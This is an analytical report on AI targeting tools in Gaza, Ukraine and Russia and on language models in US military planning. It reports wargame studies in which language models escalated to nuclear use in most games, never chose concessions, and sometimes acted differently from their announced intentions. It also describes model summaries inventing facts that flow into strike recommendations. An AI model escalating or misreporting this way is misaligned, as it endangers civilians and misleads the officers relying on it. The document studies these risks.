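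Officers told +972 Magazine, for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that in earlier wars the Israeli air force had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The table uses the magazine's figures for each campaign.

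| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The pace of attacks in 2023 was more than twice that of any earlier campaign, but nobody outside the military knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel. The military had also widened the range of targets it would attack. In the first five days, 1,329 of its 2,687 targets were power targets. Officers said the file for a high-rise always listed some connection to Hamas, such as an office on one floor. Although software can fill in such files faster, people decided that one office could justify destroying a tower.

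The Israeli military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A former intelligence officer told +972 that someone looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another, who had worked in the military's target division, said his unit was judged by the number of targets it produced.

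### Lavender: scores for people

The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of the April report, describes Lavender as software that scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

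In earlier wars, the military bombed the homes of senior commanders only, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including tens of thousands of junior members it had not routinely tracked. According to the officers, Lavender was an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% correct. After that, officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each selection.

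### Learning from known members and everyone else

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a tool for "finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method used when developers have examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed examples of anything else.

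An intelligence agency may have a list of known militants, but it rarely has a list of people it has investigated and cleared. Everyone who is not on the list of militants is "unlabelled". Most are civilians, but some are undiscovered militants the agency wants to find.

The program first learns which habits are more common among the known militants than among everyone else. Suppose 2,000 people share a pattern of calls and movements, and 80 of them, or 4%, are on the list of known militants. The true share of militants must be higher, because the list omits undiscovered ones. A standard correction divides the 4% by the proportion of all militants who are on the list. If the list has 1,000 names and the militant group has 10,000 members, that proportion is 10%, so an estimated 40% of the 2,000 people are militants. If the militant group has only 5,000 members, the estimate falls to 20%.

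The result therefore depends on a guess about the size of the group. The correction also assumes that the known militants are typical of all militants. If an agency has mostly identified militants who talk carelessly on the phone, the program will flag others who do the same and miss discreet militants.

Target-generation systems can cast suspicion on civilians who share militants' habits. The commander of Unit 8200 published a book in 2021 that recommends building a "target machine". It suggests looking for signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and moving house often. But a militant's cousin may be in the family's WhatsApp group, and by late November 2023 the war had displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza, and many had lost or swapped phones. The book does not mention Lavender, which may use other signs, but a program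 that learned these signs in peacetime could raise someone's score simply because they had fled.

Mistakes in the list of known militants spread in the same way. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, who rescue people from bombed buildings. Other rescue workers make similar calls and movements, so Lavender would tend to give them high scores too. The officers said it sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

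The solution would be data on a large number of people whom analysts had investigated and cleared. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, reported that Israel's targeting system lacked such data in the 2021 war because analysts had discarded intelligence on things they judged not to be targets. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed this.

### Where's Daddy: alerts when someone reaches home

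Where's Daddy is software that alerts officers when a person on a target list appears to have come home. Officers enter the names, and the software tracks each person's phone to detect when it reaches the family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm any other technical details.

The officers said the military often attacked suspected militants at home because surveillance systems could easily link people in Gaza to a house. One officer said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of armed conflict at the US Military Academy, argues that it may be unlawful to set up a system in a way that makes it easier to bomb homes with uninvolved relatives inside.

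As with SKYNET, the data tracks the phone, whoever is carrying it. A senior officer whom the journalists call B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Human Rights Watch considers both cell tower data and GPS too inaccurate, on their own, for precision attacks. That may underestimate GPS, which can often identify the right building.

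Errors accumulate from one tool to the next. If 90% of the people Lavender marks are militants, 90% of those militants still have their phones, and 90% of that group are still at home when the bomb lands, only about 73 of 100 strikes will hit a militant. The last two percentages are invented, but officers did describe strikes on houses whose intended target was not there.

A separate tool estimated how many civilians remained in an area. It tracked more than a million phones and coloured a map of 620 blocks according to how many residents had left. But Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, and a resident with a flat phone battery can be mistaken for one who has left. For example, if the number of active phones in a block fell from 400 to 100, software that ignored flat batteries would estimate that three-quarters of the owners had left. If half of the phones still in the block were switched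 off, only half of the owners would have left, and twice as many people would be in danger as the map suggested.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this tool in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census.

### What the officers said

The best-known claims about Lavender do not all have the same support.

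| Claim | Who made it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people flagged | Four officers | B. said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold |
| About 10% of selections wrong | Officers describing an internal check | The check covered several hundred people |
| About 20 seconds per person | B. | He was describing his own checks on junior suspects |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Two officers, one for each figure | B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again |
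| More than 100 civilian deaths allowed for a senior commander | Several officers | They said this happened on several occasions |

In his 20 seconds, B. checked only that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The military assumed that the armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a man who had been wrongly flagged. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check and before the bombing, the military separately estimated civilian deaths.

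The officers had first-hand experience, and some of them defended the software. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Defenders and critics of the system describe the same procedure, which makes the testimony harder to dismiss as a grievance. The lecture and the book also show that senior officers had wanted such a system for years. But the same journalists found and interviewed all the witnesses, and nobody has published the records that would confirm their numbers. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

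### The military's account

In a written reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the software "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for that target. It therefore denied applying fixed limits on civilian harm to whole categories of targets. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

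Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target, according to a news agency report carried by SpaceWar. Wood and colleagues write that Israel has compared its software to a glorified Excel sheet.

Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be true if the rules required an independent check and an officer spent 20 seconds on it. The denial that any software predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the speaker said his team ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants and set a threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by giving independent investigators access to its records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis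 from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

### What 3,700 people and 206 hours mean

If 10% of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or less than three eight-hour days for a team of ten. At an hour per person, the same team would need more than 460 days. Completing such careful checks within weeks would require hundreds of analysts.

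The figure of 3,700 is uncertain. If the internal check covered 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger problem is that officers later moved the threshold, and a lower threshold usually means a higher share of mistakes. At 90% accuracy, the peak list would have contained 33,300 real militants, yet Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members make up some of the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find a very large share of the fighters in Gaza. More likely, the peak list was less accurate or was based on a broader definition of a militant.

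The definition also affects what the 10% means. According to the report, the check measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas. If the checkers counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, they would have marked the selection of a rescue worker as correct. The share of people on the list who were not lawful targets could then be well above 10%.

The 3,700 figure is also not a count of people killed. Gaza's government media office, which Hamas runs, counted 14,800 deaths by the ceasefire in late November 2023, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. That leaves about 4,800 men, who would make up 13% of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak even if all of them had been on it. The count omits bodies still under the rubble, but it suggests that most people on the list did not die in those weeks. One officer said the military stopped the mass bombing of junior suspects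 after a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

The twenty-second figure likewise comes from one officer and applies to one kind of target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite only a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, and their own experiment tested American cadets, so the footnote adds no new evidence from Gaza. Experiments on how reviewers handle a machine's advice can't establish how long Israeli officers spent on each name.

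### Thresholds and permissions

Kahn and colleagues attribute the way the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. The officers' testimony supports this. People chose the threshold to apply to the scores the software calculated, and B. said his superiors constantly demanded more targets. On days without enough of them, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

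People also set how many civilians each strike was allowed to kill, and this may have mattered more than Lavender's error rate. Suppose bombs hit the homes of ten junior suspects, and each strike kills the suspect and five relatives or neighbours. If one of the suspects is a civilian, 51 civilians die. A perfect classifier would have prevented the strike on the wrong man and saved six civilians, but the other nine strikes would still have killed 45. A rule against bombing junior suspects' homes while other people were inside would have saved all 50 relatives and neighbours.

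American practice was stricter, at least on paper. Peter Gersten, a general and former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. When the target was a low-level commander, the permitted number of civilian deaths was typically zero. In Gaza, humans also chose the weapons. Three officers said the Israeli military used only unguided bombs on junior suspects because guided ones were expensive, and the unguided bombs often destroyed the whole house. The IDF replied that aircraft systems make such bombs precise and that most of the munitions it used were guided.

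The software still mattered, because without it the military could not have produced tens of thousands of names so quickly, and a permissive rule does less damage when there are only a few dozen targets. RUSI concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems used for state coercion, blames a combination of links between military systems, loose definitions of a target and the 10% error rate. It also finds that Lavender was automated enough for operators to leave the decision to the system. The paper's 10% figure appears to come from the same officers' testimony, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

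### Technology companies and later disclosures

*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a paper strongly critical of Israel, cites a report that names IBM, Amazon, Google, Palantir, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as providers of services that facilitate Israel's actions in Gaza. The list also includes Pegasus, a spyware product. It covers very different kinds of help, and a company that rents out data storage may have no part in training a targeting model. The list does not show that any of these companies built the Gospel or Lavender.

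The Guardian reported that Israel had used recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance and stored with Microsoft, to help identify bombing targets. Microsoft opened an inquiry, and in September 2025 it withdrew services on Azure, its cloud platform, from Unit 8200. A supplier can therefore cut off a military customer, but the customer may be able to move its data to another company or its own servers.

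In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained internal military documents about Server in the Sky, software that runs on computers inside Israel's Hermes drones. It detects and classifies objects in the drones' video and selects which findings to send to commanders or troops. If one drone loses sight of a target, the software can transfer the tracking to another. According to Haaretz, the military used these capabilities extensively in Gaza and later over Iran. The software resembles Maven's detectors more than Lavender, but because it runs on the drone, it filters the video before an analyst sees the results.

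## 2022 to 2026: Ukraine's battlefield data and drones that complete an attack alone

Ukraine's targeting software draws mostly on video that its own drones record over the front, whereas Israel's drew on years of surveillance of people in Gaza. Ukrainian troops share the video through a system called Delta. *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) traces Delta to volunteers who were fighting Russian-backed separatists in 2014. Their drones could find a target, but its position reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. So they built a digital map on which anyone could mark what they had seen. The army largely kept to paper maps until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but by the summer of 2025 Delta had become its standard battlefield system.

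### From drone video to a shared target

Delta's video module, Vezha, carries live feeds from many drone crews, and a detector called Avengers searches them for vehicles and equipment. *Borrow What Works*, a Modern War Institute article by James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American group assisting Ukraine, describes how a detection can lead to an attack. After the detector flags a probable vehicle, a person checks the video and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or just "unknown". The person then adds it to the map with its position, the time, an image and the name of whoever reported it. The commander responsible for the area can often order an attack without asking a distant headquarters.

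At a command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the software framed Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and doubtful cases in orange. When a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, an officer entered his coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes, though the first one missed. Another unit's chief of staff said that artillery used to take at least 20 minutes to fire after someone reported a position, and now takes three to five.

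Delta's map also includes satellite images and radio intercepts. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews, describes two other sources. Zvook, a network of microphones, recognises drones and missiles by their sound and usually reports them to Delta within 12 seconds. Griselda extracts places and equipment from intercepted Russian conversations and soldiers' chat messages, and a drone crew can then check them from the air. Delta stores the source of each observation, so a careful user can avoid counting one crew's sighting twice.

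### What the 70% detection rate covers

Ukraine's defence ministry says the Avengers software finds 70% of targets, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. The claim comes from a party to the war, and accounts differ on what the 70% refers to. Andreasen's article says the software finds 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* applies the figure to "unique units", and Janes applies it to all targets.

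Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He told Military Times that it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His estimate may not contradict the ministry's figure. If 100 vehicles are near the front and a camera can see 60 of them, a detector that finds 70% of the visible ones will find 42 of the 100. Like Maven's accuracy figures, a detection rate leaves out false positives.

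The detector may not process most of the video either. Delta handled more than 75,000 video streams a day in mid-2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, but the ministry told reporters in August that its detection system processes more than 100,000 a month. If both figures count streams the same way, the detector examines less than 5% of them.

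### Training on the archive

In 2022 no commercial product could pick out Russian equipment in drone footage, so the ministry had staff, volunteers and companies label it by hand, according to CSIS. The team wrote common rules for labelling and set aside footage for testing, including footage of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. It found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. Small models also run on the cheap chips that fit in a drone.

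Labellers can only mark what they notice. If a howitzer under a net appears in the training footage and no labeller spots it, it counts as background during training, and the model learns to ignore similar ones. To correct this, engineers need footage of places where they know from another source that a vehicle was hidden, since more video like the original would have the same problem.

In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where cleared Ukrainian developers can train and test models. Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster. Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models* reports that the Dataroom runs on Palantir's software and started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies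 are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, and one of their main tasks is building drones that intercept other drones.

In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could also use Ukrainian battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). A ministry official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their code to a Ukrainian platform and train the model there, but cannot copy the footage. This protects the data, although developers who cannot look through the footage will find it harder to work out why a model keeps missing something. A model trained on footage from Ukraine may also do badly elsewhere, as Maven's detectors did when moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

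The archive also contains the results of attacks. Ukraine's ministry counted 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, nearly twice as many as in January. Units earn points for confirmed strikes, which encourages them to upload video but also to claim as many hits as they can.

### Russia's software and strike records

Russian military scholars wrote in early 2025 that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. They had little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's lead, though they may have wanted more money for their own projects. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports their assessment and describes several Russian systems. It draws on military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels.

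| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Glaz/Groza | Turns a mark on drone video into firing data for artillery | Relatively widespread by August 2025 |
| Svod | Gives units a shared picture of the battlefield | Field trials due in autumn 2025 |
| Astra-M | Appears similar to Delta | Reported by Ukrainian military sources |
| Strike database | Records what drones hit, for analysis and AI training | Ordered in mid-2025 |

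With Glaz/Groza, a drone operator marks an object on the screen, and the software calculates its position and the settings for the guns. After the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and the software corrects the aim. According to CSIS, this has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. A person still finds and marks the target, so the time saved comes from faster calculation and communication.

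Svod combines reconnaissance feeds, map layers and data on the state of units, according to NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*. An earlier Russian system with a similar aim went into production by 2018 but had unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming.

Russia's strike database resembles Ukraine's archive. Each pilot's footage carries a personal number, which makes it harder to falsify results and lets instructors follow the pilot's progress. Much of this comes from a Russian defence ministry video, which CSIS thinks is probably part of a propaganda effort. A Russian colonel also claimed that drones carry out up to 80% of fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. Ukraine claims more than 6,600 drone strikes a day, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Ukraine's includes attacks on individual soldiers and small drones,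 and the colonel may have counted differently.

### When the radio link fails

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video sent over a radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies to drown out the signal. It is often close to the troops it protects, so the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches, while the pilot's signal weakens with distance. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

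With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself through this last part of the flight. While the link still works, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen. The software stores that part of the image, looks for the closest match in each new frame and adjusts the drone's course to follow it. Because the camera and computer are both on board, the drone can continue the attack after the link is jammed. The pilot then cannot stop it, even if a civilian car pulls up next to the target.

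A drone can follow an object without recognising it. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, explains that Russia's Molniya drone follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background, and does not classify it as a tank or a lorry. The pilot judges what the object is. If the lock slips to another object, the drone cannot detect the error. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya can track objects this way, and the basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

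CSIS's 2025 study reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian forces and manufacturers, not a controlled trial. A strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

Such a large gain is possible even if the software aims no better than a pilot. Suppose pilots hit the target in 80% of attacks when the link holds, but jamming cuts the link in four attacks out of five, so only 16% of all attacks succeed. If terminal guidance lets nine drones in ten continue to the target, and 80% of those hit it, the success rate rises to 72%.

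This would also explain why experienced Ukrainian pilots often switch the function off. Andreasen found that many prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they destroy more targets that way. They can choose the exact point to hit, and they notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. Terminal guidance helps most when the link is failing or the pilot is a beginner. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

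### Two hits out of three

Drones with such software were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. That figure comes from one side in the war, and it doesn't show whether a larger share of attacks succeeded.

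The ministry was also comparing products from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had three attempts and needed two hits to pass, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported. Six of the seven passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor.

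Three attempts are too few to measure how reliable any one company's drone is. A drone that hits the target half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 90% of the time has a 97% chance. If all seven systems hit the target only half the time, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of six or more passing, so the group was probably better than that. But passing does not show that a drone can distinguish a Russian vehicle from a Ukrainian one.

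Ukraine is also automating air defence. In June 2026 an interceptor shot down a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, after an operator selected it with one click, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The article describes the process as 95% automated. Jet-powered Shaheds fly at 500 to 600 km/h, so an interceptor that recognises and follows its target without waiting for a pilot has a clear advantage. Mistakes are less likely to kill people than in an attack on a vehicle, because a Shahed has no crew.

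### Has a drone chosen its own target?

In all these cases a person chose a particular object. A drone that instead searches an area and attacks whatever fits its criteria is an autonomous weapon. CSIS found in March 2025 that fully autonomous systems were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine.

The best evidence that this has changed comes from the V2U, a Russian drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used it as a fully autonomous weapon, and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them back after launch.

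A drone without a radio may not be choosing its own target, since it could be flying to coordinates that someone entered beforehand, as some missiles do. Bondar therefore also considers the rest of the wreckage and the drones' behaviour. The drones carried an Nvidia computer powerful enough to run a detection model, and reportedly had one installed. Observers had seen V2Us select targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise one another. Together these findings make autonomous attacks more likely than not. The civilian casualties are weak evidence of autonomy, since drones with human pilots also kill civilians.

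Most of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate. Bondar cross-checked her sources and interviewed foreign experts, but an independent laboratory could establish more by examining a recovered computer. The computer's mission file might show whether someone had entered a particular target or only an area to search.

The number of such attacks is even less certain. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). His estimate predates the versions without modems, so it is not a count of autonomous attacks.

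The evidence for other Russian claims of autonomy is weaker. The maker of the Lancet said it had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, which suggested advanced automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no confirmed use of them in combat.

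There is less public evidence about Ukraine's own drones. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control, but it does not describe a specific attack. Andreasen writes that systems which search, select and attack on their own "remain uncommon", which allows that some may exist. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the area of a target, where the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself. He considers it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons and warns that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or Ukrainian troops.

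Matviyuk and the other Ukrainian manufacturers who spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. With terminal guidance, they can do this because the pilot selects the vehicle before the link fails. If a drone starts searching for a target only after losing contact, the operator's last decision is where to send it.

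## 2023 to 2026: Language models in military planning and targeting

The detectors in Ukraine's drones analyse images, but much of a military staff's work is reading reports and writing plans. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write commands for other software. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five such models on military planning in a simulated conflict (cited in Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Less than three years later, American forces were using one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, in the war against Iran.

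### What a language model adds to a targeting platform

An analyst can ask the software in plain English which warehouses near a port received fuel lorries this month. It finds relevant reports even if they use other words, such as "tanker" or "depot", and can condense forty reports into a page.

Maven could already rank weapons by distance and fuel, which are measurable. Ranking sites by their importance to the enemy is less straightforward because there is no agreed measure. If an officer asks a language model to do it, the same request may produce a different order the next time. The model can also draft courses of action, which are outline plans of what each unit would do, when, and at what risk.

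An agent is a language model that sends commands to other programs, reads the results and picks the next step. An agent asked about a warehouse might query the target database, request a new satellite image, run a detector on it and write a draft nomination. Nobody sees the intermediate results unless the designers build in a pause, so errors can accumulate, as with Israel's chain of tools in Gaza. If nothing corrects them, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time will get all ten right only about 82% of the time.

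### How an invented fact reaches a recommendation

A language model produces likely text, and a likely sentence can be false. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports about a customs shed. In March, a drone crew saw soldiers unload crates there. In May, an aid worker mentioned that displaced families were sleeping in the shed. The other 38 reports are mostly about traffic at the port. The model writes, "Soldiers have stored weapons in the shed since March." It has replaced "crates" with "weapons", perhaps because the two words often appear together in military reports, and it has left out the families, who are mentioned in only one line of one report.

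A second program ranks the shed high on a list of targets because it is a weapons store. A third recommends a strike at night, when the dock workers have gone home and the families are asleep. A fourth drafts a legal paragraph stating that the shed is a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians is low. Each step follows from the one before, so the officer who must approve the strike sees four documents that agree, but all of them depend on the same false sentence.

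Linking each sentence to its source lets the officer catch the invented fact by clicking on "weapons" and finding "crates", but it doesn't reveal the omission, because the summary has no sentence about the families to click on. Someone would have to read the original reports or search separately for signs of civilians, which would take up some of the time the summary saved.

Software could do part of that search. Several targeting experts hope that more AI will help fix such problems, for example through automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Joint Staff also expects, in its revised targeting doctrine, that AI will compare data from several platforms to confirm it. That works only if the data come from separate sources. But the Joint Staff warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

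### Claude's role in Maven

Officials have confirmed little about what Claude did. On 11 March 2026 Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data on their operations against Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said all the Maven work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers "months ago". His remarks confirm that Maven had used Anthropic's models, but not for which tasks.

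The more specific claims come from the press. Military Times reports, without naming a source, that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Former officials and contractors described a more modest role to the BBC, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting. They said that analysts reviewed satellite and drone images in Maven, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Their account is better supported than the claim about legal justifications because they had worked with the Pentagon, though they were not speaking for it.

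If Claude did draft legal justifications, a lawyer who checked a draft against the evidence could still reject the strike. Correcting only the wording would add no check, because a model asked to justify a strike will tend to produce reasons in favour of it.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be true even if software ranked the targets and largely determined which ones an officer had time to consider before choosing. None of these accounts shows that Claude selected the school at Minab that an American missile hit on the first day of the war.

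### The network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. It is unclear from his description whether the agents would only fetch images or also write target nominations, and which steps they could take without approval.

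An announcement also doesn't prove that agents are in use. In July, Stanley's office was training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, told Vincent, "I can't build agents." Work that took the official four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. Classified networks may be further along.

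### Simulated nuclear crises

A language model that drafts courses of action might favour aggressive ones. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders. In a wargame that Rivera and colleagues ran with invented countries, most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models tested are now several generations old.

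*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

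In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces on the battlefield. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more severe one. Payne's count of all-out war includes those accidents, so the 95% may also include games in which an accident turned a threat into a nuclear strike.

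The scoring also gave a model that was playing to win a good reason to escalate, even though fighting wore down both sides' forces. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with enough territory won. But the rules don't fully explain how the models behaved. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

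GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, usually by escalating much further. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in August 2026, gives a very different impression. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked every question five times and shuffled the possible answers each time.

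| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play a leader against another model | Recommend one of a fixed set of options |
| Data | 21 games, 329 turns | About 380,000 answers on four nuclear topics |
| Nuclear use | In 95% of games | In under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Nuclear threats | Threats of strategic strikes in 76% of games | In 8% to 22% of answers on escalation, depending on the model |

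The two figures for nuclear use measure different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The difference in counting explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from the models and the set-up. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the set-up clearly matters a lot.

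### From a game to advice in a real crisis

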